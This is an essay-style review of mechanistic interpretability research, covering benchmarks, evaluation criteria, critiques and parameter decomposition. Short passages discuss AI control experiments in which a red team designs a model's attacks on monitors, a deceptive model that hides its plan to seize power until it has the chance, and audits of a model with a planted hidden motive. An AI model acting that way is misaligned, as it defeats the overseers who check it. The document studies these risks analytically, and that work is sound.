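In the first track, teams look for circuits. The organisers score nine circuits per task, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the network, and compute the faithfulness of each:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the whole network, and ∅ the network with everything replaced by values from the contrasting prompt. The organisers then plot f against circuit size and take two scores from the curve. The performance score is the area under the curve, which is high if the circuits do the task well. The distance score is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, which is low if the circuits behave like the model.

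The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented figures and equal weight on three circuit sizes, that one method's circuits have faithfulness of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. Their performance is 0.83 and their distance is 0.17. Another method's circuits have faithfulness of 1.5, 2.0 and 1.6. Their performance is 1.7, about twice as high, but their distance is 0.7, which is worse, because they push towards the right answer far more strongly than the model does.

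The same thing happened in the competition. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a method that averaged the results of four others got the best performance score, 2.43, where circuits that exactly matched the model would get about 1. That method also had a distance from the model of only 0.03. Circuits that average 2.43 are at least 1.43 from the model, so the method must have produced a separate set of circuits for each score. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method depends on which score is used.

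On this much-studied task, an existing method had already reached a distance of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for choosing connections at random, so there was little room to improve, and the best entries reached 0.02. One team got strong results on several tasks by resampling the training prompts and dropping any connection that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Results also transferred poorly. A method that traced whole paths scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in a small Qwen model, where random choice scored 0.72. Two of the three teams in this track submitted results for only three of the eleven combinations of task and model. None of the teams' methods has a score on the benchmark's one test with a known answer, which uses artificial transformers with circuits built in.

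In the second track, teams look for a variable, such as the country a city belongs to. They propose a way to translate a layer's activations into features and say which features hold the variable. The organisers then copy those features from one run into another and count how often the answer changes as it should. The strongest existing method, which learns a rotation of the activations, succeeded on average 58% of the time for countries in the Llama model. A new version with a simple nonlinear function reached 70%, but it did not improve results on the carried digit in addition, where it scored 53% and the old method scored 54%.

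Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear translations might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, the problem that Sutter's team had shown with random networks. SAEs did poorly here too. For countries in Llama, selecting among SAE features succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 53% for the raw coordinates of the activation. The competition therefore settled a few comparisons under agreed rules, much as repeated measurements of a constant would, but it did not settle whether a high score means a good explanation.

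### Five ways to score an explanation

Barez and colleagues want a broader test. They complain that researchers often show favourable examples, omit obvious baselines and reward explanations for being persuasive, and they regard standard evaluation as necessary if the field is to become a cumulative science. They propose to judge every method on five counts:

- *Attribution faithfulness:* do the importance scores it gives to parts of a network match the measured effects of intervening on them?
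- *Completeness:* how much of the behaviour do those parts account for?
- *Stability:* do the findings survive a new random seed, a different setting or a paraphrased prompt?
- *Causal validity:* are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- *Human interpretability:* do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it?

Each comes with formulas. If M is the model's performance on a behaviour and S a set of parts, then

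necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(whole model),

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(whole model).

By these formulas, Wang's circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87, but its three name mover heads have a necessity of only 0.05 because of self-repair. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that redundant pathways make strict necessity hard to establish.

Specificity also has a weakness, because it depends on which other behaviours the researcher lists. It is the effect of removing S on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and the others listed. If removing some heads lowers performance by 3 units on the name task and 2 on the colour task, their specificity for the name task is 3/5, or 0.6. If the researcher leaves the colour task off the list, it is 1.

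Human interpretability may be the hardest test to pass. Karvonen's prediction experiment approximated this test, using AI agents in place of people, and none of the tools passed.

Barez and colleagues present the framework as a starting point. They concede that other formulas could work as well, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that scoring a method on all five criteria could take too many resources for large studies. They did not score any existing method this way. MIB covers less, but researchers have competed on it.

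### Replication and auditing

Researchers in this field often replicate one another's results, but usually as a step towards new work, as Merullo's team did with the indirect-object circuit. Barez and colleagues have published code notebooks that reproduce key findings, and a group called Second Look Research aims to produce open replications of interpretability and safety papers in one place.

Lan and colleagues think this is too haphazard. They point to the dispute over group multiplication, where the first two rival papers had both passed peer review. They say much of the useful criticism is in Discord servers, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers cannot find it and it may disappear. Researchers also gain little prestige from checking part of someone else's paper.

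Their remedy is a public platform with continuous reviewing. Users would post failed replications, partial results and objections at any time, and their profiles would record this work as a kind of portfolio. They would also draft guidelines and debate each one with evidence. Another tool would track the assumptions behind each claim and alert the claim's followers when one is refuted. For example, many interventions assume that networks store variables along linear directions, so if someone made a convincing case against linearity, the tool would flag all of them for review.

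Biologists have already agreed on the minimum information that a report of a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, must include so that others can interpret and repeat the experiment. Lan and colleagues want similarly minimal rules, partly to answer the objection that standards would stifle new ideas, and they warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. Their platform has no active users yet.

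Kuhn would probably have seen the call for reporting rules as a sign of immaturity, since he thought that scientists in a mature field seldom need to write their standards down. Lan and colleagues themselves say it is still unclear what counts as good experimental practice. But biologists wrote reporting rules for microarray experiments while sharing most of their theory, so the call for rules is weaker evidence of immaturity than the disagreement about what a faithfulness score should measure.

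### Four other agendas

Interpretability looks less exceptional when compared with other work on AI safety. Its community also isn't large. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on that branch of the field.

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. One proposal is debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and others found that short written arguments for and against an answer did not help people with hard reading questions from the QuALITY dataset. In 2023 Julian Michael and others used the same dataset with longer debates between people. Judges who could not read the passage were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might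 be lying. Akbir Khan and others replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024 and also found that debate helped. Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind then tried more kinds of task and found mixed results outside reading questions. This sequence of studies is at least as orderly as most of the work on circuits.

AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers and study how to use it safely anyway. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and others at Redwood Research had GPT-4 write programs while a weaker, trusted model looked for hidden flaws and people checked a few suspicious cases. One team designed the safeguards and another designed the model's attack. Researchers later moved to agents that carry out long series of commands, and the UK's AI Security Institute has helped build ControlArena, a shared library for such experiments.

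Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute's Inspect framework lets anyone run many of these tests in a common format and is as good a shared tool as TransformerLens. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents. One of its problems, which Nate Soares and others set out in 2015, is how to design an agent that neither resists being shut down nor tries to cause its own shutdown.

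| Question | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | AI control | Capability evaluations | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary? | Everyone means the same by "residual stream" but not by "feature". | Debate researchers share terms such as "judge" and "consultancy". | "Trusted" and "untrusted" models have settled meanings. | Developers share test names but define dangerous levels differently. | Theorems use exact terms, but "agent" has no agreed definition. |
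| Shared tools? | TransformerLens and Gemma Scope work on the same open models. | Several teams reuse QuALITY, each with its own judges. | ControlArena supplies common settings for experiments. | Inspect runs many tests in one format. | Researchers share mathematics and need little software. |
| Repeated exemplar? | Students and benchmark designers both reuse the indirect-object task. | Four teams in turn studied debate or its arguments on reading questions. | Later teams extended the 2023 programming experiment to agents. | Many teams use hacking puzzles with a hidden text to find. | The shutdown problem still attracts new proposals. |
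| Do results accumulate? | Three teams corrected one another on group multiplication. | Longer debates helped where short arguments had failed. | New safeguards have to beat older ones under attack. | Stronger models exhaust a test, and its replacement starts a new scale. | Theorems last, but researchers have changed frameworks several times. |
| Agreed standard? | One circuit scored from below 0% to above 100%. | Judges' accuracy is clear only where someone knows the answer. | A safeguard must survive the best attack the other team finds. | A low score may mean only that testers did not try hard enough. | A proof settles the theorem but not whether it applies to real AI. |

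Interpretability has the best exemplars and probably the richest record of correcting errors, but it doesn't clearly lead on tools. Control researchers have a clearer standard, since both teams know what would count as defeat, although the attacking team may be less inventive than a future model. Agent foundations does worst on most of the questions, but its theorems are the most secure results in the table.

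### Method or object

Some of interpretability's advantage comes from what it studies. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, and Wang's, Conmy's and Miller's teams all worked on exactly the same weights. An experimenter can send a critic the whole set-up. Debate researchers, by contrast, have to recruit new judges, who differ from the last ones. Control researchers mostly have to imitate the hostile model they study. Capability testers care most about the newest commercial models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer and which developers eventually withdraw.

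Availability cannot be the whole explanation, because people could download networks long before the field had common problems. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers were visualising the insides of an image classifier by 2014, and that others trained many probes on language models between 2016 and 2019. Researchers in computer vision and language processing asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but often treated them as separate lines of research. Later they had circuits to copy, common software and a single dominant architecture to use it on. Availability also hasn't made agent foundations into normal science, although a mathematical proof is as easy to copy and check as any network.

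Private models provide the best evidence that access to the object of study matters. Anthropic used private weights for its graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and its study of Claude's workspace, so other researchers repeated parts of the work on open models. They could check whether the method worked, and sometimes whether the same mechanism appeared, but not whether Anthropic had described Claude correctly. The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Gemma Scope 2 has 27 billion. Outside researchers can therefore correct one another most easily on models well below the strongest ones.

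AI control research offers a way to separate the two explanations, because researchers can run many control experiments on open models with shared code. If the object of study matters most, control research should soon have as many replications and corrections as circuit research. If control research still has fewer, interpretability's exemplars and methods explain more of the difference.

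## The streetlight objection: is the field popular because it is tractable?

Open networks make it easy for interpretability researchers to correct one another, but they may also determine what people study. In an old joke, a drunk man loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Critics say that interpretability researchers do the same, joining the field because they can get clean results quickly, whether or not those results have any bearing on the dangers of advanced AI.

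This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains it with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months working on how to get a model to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with its sensors. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, produces small but tangible results, and stays. Funders keep supporting him because they can measure his progress but not its value. If this happens to enough people, most of the field ends up working on easy problems.

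Something similar can happen within a single team. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explained why his group at Google DeepMind had kept improving its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a mediocre metric: "this is a number and we can try to do better on this."

Wentworth acknowledges that his argument does not show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. He is also less critical of interpretability than of most current alignment work. Replying to Leo Gao in the comments, he wrote that about 90% of interpretability was worthless, but that the field looked much more like his idea of a healthy one. He thought it might be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as there seems to be.

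### Who works on interpretability and who pays for it

The clearest evidence that the field is popular concerns beginners. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued that too many junior researchers were choosing it. He counted 14 interpretability projects among the 16 final projects on the ARENA course in June 2023, which is not very surprising because ARENA teaches interpretability. He also reported that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other events, which is harder to explain away. He called the subject a "honeypot" that attracts technical people who would mostly do more good elsewhere. He was less sure that too many senior researchers worked on it.

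Figures for the whole field are rougher. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in his 2022 estimate. Interpretability was one of the three largest categories, along with language model safety and a miscellaneous group. The Shallow Review's estimate of 30 to 60 people in pragmatic interpretability would be 5% to 10% of McAleese's total. Pragmatic interpretability is only one branch, so the share for all of interpretability must be higher, though the two sources may count people differently.

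Interpretability, however, received only a minority of the technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research, made in 2024. Of the $28 million it granted, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, leaving about $9 million for interpretability and everything else. The figures come from an October 2024 post whose author, according to Longterm Wiki, spent a few hours going through the grant database. They also leave out what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend on their own interpretability teams, which is probably a large part of total spending on interpretability.

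Some funders now pay specifically for work on the dangers that critics have in mind. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a Schmidt Sciences programme that offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models.

*A genealogy of AI safety* gives the broadest measure of the shift towards tractable work by counting events in the field's history. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The shift fits Wentworth's account, but it would also have happened if researchers had been waiting for capable models to experiment on.

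### The wrong problem

Segerie asked how interpretability could protect anyone from a deceptive model and found no convincing answer. One proposal, which Nanda calls enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. Segerie replied that features are not dangerous individually. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that recognises them in photographs. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of harmless features for the date, its location and its user's needs, and removing them would make it worse at its job.

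He also borrowed an argument from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A robot that cleans factories has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model might do what its overseers want because that is generally a good way to gain influence, and not plan to seize power until it had the chance. An auditor who read its activations before then would find no such plan.

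Segerie therefore preferred to prevent deception, for instance by keeping models' reasoning in plain English so that people can monitor it. He predicted that if DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a model, it would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting.

The best-known reply comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that looking for deceit by talking to a model is a bit like trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wants developers to train a model by other means, then use interpretability as an independent check on whether the training worked. He thinks they should hesitate to train on what they find, because the model could then learn to pass the check.

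Since 2023, researchers have looked for hidden goals and awareness of being tested in models, so the complaint that they ignore the dangers is out of date. Segerie's prediction about prompting has held up better, since the tools that helped most in *AuditBench* only varied the conversation. His doubts about lists of features also stand, and Anthropic's researchers accept that finding no dangerous reasoning in their graphs would be only modest evidence of safety. The argument about the robot remains open too, because better tools for reading activations can only find what a model is representing at the time.

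### Models and tasks that are too simple

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a different complaint in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of blog posts that he discussed on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. He argued that the hard part of explaining a network is coming up with the right hypothesis, and that circuit researchers avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks with obvious solutions, such as copying a word or adding two numbers. Nobody needs a neural network for a task that a person can easily program, he reasoned, and he expected the failures of advanced AI to come from mechanisms that are much harder to guess.

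He also objected that papers seldom said how the researchers had chosen their task. If a method works on one task in ten, a team that tries twenty tasks will find about two successes. If the team publishes only those, the method will appear to work every time.

A working circuit also doesn't prove much by itself. Casper cited a 2020 study in which Ramanujan and others got networks to perform tasks just by deleting the weights that did not help, without adjusting any. A researcher who removes everything that does not help with a task may therefore be building a solution and mistaking it for the one the network uses.

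Casper praised the studies of curve detectors and modular addition, writing that they left little room for doubt about how the networks worked. But he would not accept them as progress on safety until interpretability tools beat other methods at something an engineer wanted to do.

The dispute over group multiplication weakens one part of his case. Three teams took about twenty months to find the right hypothesis for this toy problem, so toy problems can be useful practice.

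Researchers have answered the complaint about small models more fully than the others. Anthropic has since applied its tools to several commercial Claude models, and one tool pointed to faulty training data as the cause of a real bug. But researchers have not explained anything in large models as thoroughly as curve detectors.

In 2024 Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers: speculation, basic science, toy demonstrations, useful engineering and net benefit for safety. He placed Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that constantly brought up the bridge because Anthropic had amplified one feature, among the toy demonstrations. He thought a study by Lisa Schut and others had just reached useful engineering. They extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. Segerie had doubted that people could learn anything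 radically new by looking inside a network. The study is a good counterexample, though it concerns chess and not safety.

Casper also made numerical predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs. He listed things the paper might do, gave each a probability p, and awarded 1 − p points if the paper did it and −p if it did not. The total is therefore

score = (number of things done) − (sum of the probabilities).

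The paper scored −0.74, meaning it accomplished about 0.74 fewer things than he had expected. Few critics test their judgement this way. He was soon too optimistic again. A prediction market gave SAEs a 63% chance of beating other methods at a practical task within a year, and he thought the chance was higher. Some months later, DeepMind's team published its negative results on SAEs.

### The wrong level of description

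Larger models may not help if researchers describe them in the wrong terms. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, blame the field's disappointments on its basic assumption that a large network's behaviour reduces to a few simple mechanisms. They think such a network is a complex system, like the weather. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

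One of their examples is a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers looked for the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task. The search took months, and the parts they found did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, someone could presumably build a much smaller model to do the same. A short explanation will probably leave out the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and these are often where the risks lie.

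This is a strong argument against a complete explanation of a large model, but a weaker one against explanations of single behaviours. Anthropic's team did not have to summarise all of Claude 3.5 Haiku to show that it reached "Austin" through an intermediate step, "Texas". But a guarantee that a model will never do something must cover rare cases, so the argument is strongest against the field's most ambitious goals.

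Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units. They argue that studying a model's individual parts may reveal little, because the model often behaves much as before when researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering. Like its rivals, the method has to beat simple prompting, which ranked first for steering on AxBench.

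Potts replies to such pessimism that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, and that biologists seem undaunted. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied had the same three properties. Neural networks are also not designed in the same sense as a microprocessor, because their mechanisms emerge in training.

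Critics accuse mechanistic interpretability of choosing easy problems and also of attempting the impossible. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the field has faced criticism of both its tractability and the significance of its results. The two complaints are compatible if first results come easily but a full explanation is out of reach. Wentworth's selection effect would be especially strong in such a field, because newcomers would keep making progress without getting near the goal.

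Researchers have since moved somewhat towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. Steering vectors and natural language autoencoders both work on whole activations, without tracing individual neurons. In a July 2025 interview, Nanda told Wiblin that his hopes for the field had gone from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### The case for starting with tractable problems

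On Kuhn's account, normal scientists choose puzzles because they are solvable, not because they are important, so he would not have seen the streetlight objection as a reason to deny that interpretability is normal science. He also thought this narrow focus is productive, because it makes a community study a small part of nature in a depth that nobody would otherwise attempt. If the critics are right that interpretability researchers choose problems for their tractability, the field is closer to normal science.

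One reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation. For example, if one problem is ten times as important as another, but researchers are a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, it is worth a tenth as much effort. Wentworth can reply that this calculation favours the easier problem only if that problem has some importance of its own.

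Gao defends the field by comparing it with language model research around 2019. When GPT-2 wrote a passable news story about unicorns, it was unclear whether that was a step towards general intelligence or an amusing trick. Many experts thought work on such models avoided the real problem, but scaling them up turned out to be big progress. Progress on a hard problem therefore doesn't always look like work on its hardest part. Gao accepts that interpretability could still be a dead end.

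Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie, objected to judging new science by its foreseeable uses, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that were very hard to imagine beforehand. Potts points out that number theory seemed useless until modern encryption, as did theoretical physics until the atomic bomb. These examples show that obscure subjects can turn out to matter, but they don't include the ones that never did. Potts also advises interpretability researchers to diversify away from AI safety, which would protect the field from this criticism without helping alignment.

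The sceptics are also making quite a strong claim. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, takes him to mean that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of possible futures. A defender can rebut this by pointing to some plausible futures in which it helps. Even the sceptic whose remarks open *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* says it is hard to be confident that a new field will fail, though he finds current work very far from useful.

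Segerie answered most of this by pointing to opportunity cost. He argued that each person who joins the field could instead have worked on something like dangerous-capability benchmarks or the technical side of regulation, though he did not want the research to stop.

### Amodei's race

Kuhn's scientists could wait for their puzzles to become useful. Amodei thinks AI developers cannot, and describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In April 2025 he bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems even in very advanced models. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would come at least three years after the systems it is supposed to inspect.

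He concedes that a gap remains between theory and practical value. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he suspected that even a small model has a billion or more, so the known features would be at most about 3% of the total.

To close the gap, he wants other companies to invest more and governments to require developers to disclose their safety practices. He also supports controls on chip exports to China, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of a year or two and let them use part of it for interpretability. He urges academics to join partly because they can study much of the subject without huge computing resources, which is the same attraction the critics complain about. He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes to sell interpretability to industries that value explanations.

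Amodei set Anthropic a nearer goal, that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The company's 2026 audit of a model with a planted motive fell far short of that. Without access to the training data, AI agents missed the motive more than 80% of the time, even with the newest tool.

If the tools won't be ready in time, one alternative is to slow AI down. Segerie argued for this in 2023 and proposed waiting a couple of decades before reconsidering. Amodei wrote in his essay that he was quite sceptical that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address the risk, given how much money is at stake, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. Someone who agrees with Amodei has more reason to back an uncertain field than someone who thinks, as Segerie did, that governments and companies can choose to wait.

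## Paradigm, crisis or no paradigm: how researchers classify the field

Someone who backs interpretability despite Amodei's deadline still has to decide whether to improve its present methods or look for replacements. Researchers often argue about this in Kuhn's terms, disagreeing over whether the field has no paradigm yet, has one that is failing, or is only now settling on one.

### Sharkey's waves

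Lee Sharkey, who did some of the early work on SAEs and is now at Goodfire, argued in June 2025 that the field has never lacked a paradigm. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* traces that paradigm to computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Researchers in that tradition already thought that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that the same neurons can hold several representations. The methods also predate the field. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what particular neurons do by finding stimuli that strongly excited them, much as interpretability researchers now collect the texts that most activate a feature. The two fields also count the same kinds of findings as contributions, such as a 2005 paper on a brain cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston and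 a 2021 paper on an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump.

Sharkey didn't mean this as praise. He thinks that computational neuroscience has made rather little progress because brains are so hard to study, and that interpretability researchers are free to be unhappy with what they inherited.

Sharkey divides the field's history into waves, which are small paradigms inside the inherited one. From about 2012 to 2021, some machine learning researchers doubted that networks had any interesting structure inside, so finding any was a contribution. Neurons with several meanings then caused a crisis. Sharkey finds the crisis odd, because neuroscientists had already described such neurons, perhaps as early as 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity". Elhage's study of superposition in 2022 began a new wave. That wave's main tool, the SAE, adapts sparse coding, a method neuroscientists had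 used since the 1990s.

This second wave has its own anomalies, such as feature splitting and the lack of an agreed definition of a feature. Sharkey thinks a crisis began in 2025, finally set off by Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs. He says a crisis doesn't require everyone to be discontented, and he counts Anthropic's attribution graphs as real progress within the old approach.

The open discontent and the turn to philosophy do match Kuhn's symptoms. But the move from neurons to SAEs looks less like a revolution than Sharkey's scheme suggests. Olah's team had already said in 2020 that features are directions, named superposition, and guessed why networks use it. Later researchers found a tool for a problem already stated, which is close to what Kuhn meant by solving a puzzle. Parameter decomposition, an approach from Sharkey's own team that he tentatively offers as the start of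 a third wave, is a better candidate for a revolution because it rejects the claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks.

### Splitting up the weights

SAEs decompose a network's activations, while parameter decomposition splits its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for components that meet three conditions:

1. The components add up to the network's actual weights.
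2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Each component is as simple as possible.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, its weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and only one input is ever on at a time. A good decomposition has two components. One reads the first input and writes (2, 1) to the output, and the other reads the second input and writes (1, 3). They add up to the matrix, and each input needs only one of them.

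Splitting the matrix into its four numbers also satisfies the first condition, but then every input needs two components. Keeping the matrix whole satisfies the first two conditions, but the single component does both jobs, which explains nothing. The right split also depends on the data. If the inputs were always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the best components would read the sum and the difference of the two inputs.

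Sharkey calls components that meet these conditions the network's mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism. Unlike the idea of a "meaningful" feature in *Zoom In*, this definition doesn't depend on what people can put into words. The difficulty is now in defining "simple". Braun's team measured simplicity by rank, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix reads and writes, and Sharkey has said they are not fully happy with that measure.

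### Progress since 2025

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced the original method five months later in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), acknowledging that it needed too much computing and was too sensitive to its settings. Their version used pieces that each read one direction and wrote one direction, and it learned to predict which pieces an input needs. It handled models only slightly larger than before. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another group's variant, which reconstructs gradients (how the output would shift if the weights changed) instead of the weights themselves.

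In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about a quarter of the size of the smallest model in Gemma Scope 2. It decomposed everything except the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The method had room for 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each position in a text.

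The main innovation was a harsher test of which pieces matter. The method gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position, then multiplies the piece by a number m, where

g ≤ m ≤ 1.

A piece with g = 1 must stay at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full. An adversary searches for the strengths m that change the model's output most, and training reduces the damage it can do. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the "unimportant" pieces together would miss them. The adversary exposes the error by deleting only one. Wang's naive circuit for the indirect-object task may have scored well because its omissions cancelled out like this. In the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team says its results cast doubt on most other methods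 for finding subnetworks.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when the researchers run it on the pieces alone. The last column gives the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
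| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces that supposedly explain each prediction reproduce a much less trained model. The adversary also succeeds if it searches for long enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps but 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random interference from parts that play almost no role, but they can't say how much robustness is enough. They also concede that they have no principled measure of simplicity.

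The results on the anomalies are better. When the team varied the available room from half to four times the original, the number of pieces in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 (by a different count from the one above), while transcoders used nearly all the extra entries. This is good evidence against feature splitting, at least in small models. The decomposition of attention, which transcoders handle badly, was also informative. A single pair of pieces produced much of the model's attention to recent tokens across several heads, a job that researchers would usually assign to one previous-token head.

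In a practical test, the team rewrote one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and standard methods have also beaten SAEs in many tests. Fine-tuning on only ten examples did less damage to nearby text than the hand edit, but more across the dataset as a whole. The team had picked the task to suit its method and called the result a proof of concept.

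The team considers the method "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A commenter on the announcement doubted that it suits the circuits that matter most, because the reasoning behind serious deception might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method finds components that are constantly in use, such as the pair for recent tokens, but would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if all were active at every position of every prompt.

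### Whether the approach is new

Adam Shai agreed with much of Sharkey's essay but doubted that decomposing weights differs fundamentally from decomposing activations. He rewrote Sharkey's case for the new approach as a case for "activation decomposition", which SAE researchers already practise. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an AXRP podcast interview, Filan likewise asked whether the method was almost a sparse autoencoder for the network. Sharkey agreed that the methods are similar, since both try to describe a network with few objects, but answered that weights perform the computation and activations are its results. He also reminded Shai that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave.

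Later work gives Shai's objection some support. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each component as one direction that reads from the activations, another that writes to them, and a rule for when the component is active. A transcoder entry fits much the same description, but the important difference is that the components must add up to weights that already exist, whereas researchers can always give a transcoder more entries.

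Sharkey takes this to mean that no mechanism can go missing. Another commenter replied that researchers might explain many small components but be left with a large one they can't explain. The 2026 method does leave a remainder, but dropping it raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. That answers the worry about the remainder in this model, though it doesn't show that people can understand all 10,000 pieces.

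### Neuroscience or a neighbouring field

A commenter with a background in neuroscience also disputed Sharkey's claim about the field's ancestry. The commenter said the shared ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when psychology, neuroscience and AI overlapped and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worked for a time in a psychology department. Removing a part to see what happens is also the most basic experiment in nearly every science. The commenter agreed that computational neuroscience is the best candidate if the inherited paradigm can't come from machine learning, but thought this a low bar.

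Sharkey says that whether mechanistic interpretability has a paradigm depends on which field it is considered part of. He says it has one as a branch of neuroscience, but thinks people could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning, because its researchers have had to fight for recognition and are still establishing an agreed set of facts and practices.

Another commenter asked why he had left out other research on explaining AI models. Judging by the history in Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), this was a serious omission. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of the insides of language models by 2016, and in 2018 they founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, that quickly became one of the most popular in their field. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, where the approach was new,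 to distinguish it from methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. When his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already using probes, studying single neurons and attention heads, and debating correlation and causation.

Many of the newcomers came from outside machine learning because they worried about existential risk. Until about mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack or at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up AI. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing old methods. By then "mechanistic" often identified a researcher's social circle more than a method. In his 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for the method.

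The split probably slowed research. By 2019, NLP researchers knew that a badly designed probe can appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2025, SAE researchers reported that features from random transformers got about the same automated interpretability scores as features from trained ones. The measurements differ, but anyone who knew the probing literature would have run the random-network check early. Bricken's team ran one in 2023, though researchers kept treating interpretable features as evidence for some time afterwards.

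Saphra and Wiegreffe also saw the communities converging, partly because the newer one brought money, students and attention. They also complained that members of the newer community seldom submitted work to the BlackboxNLP workshop, which hosted the public competition on MIB a year later.

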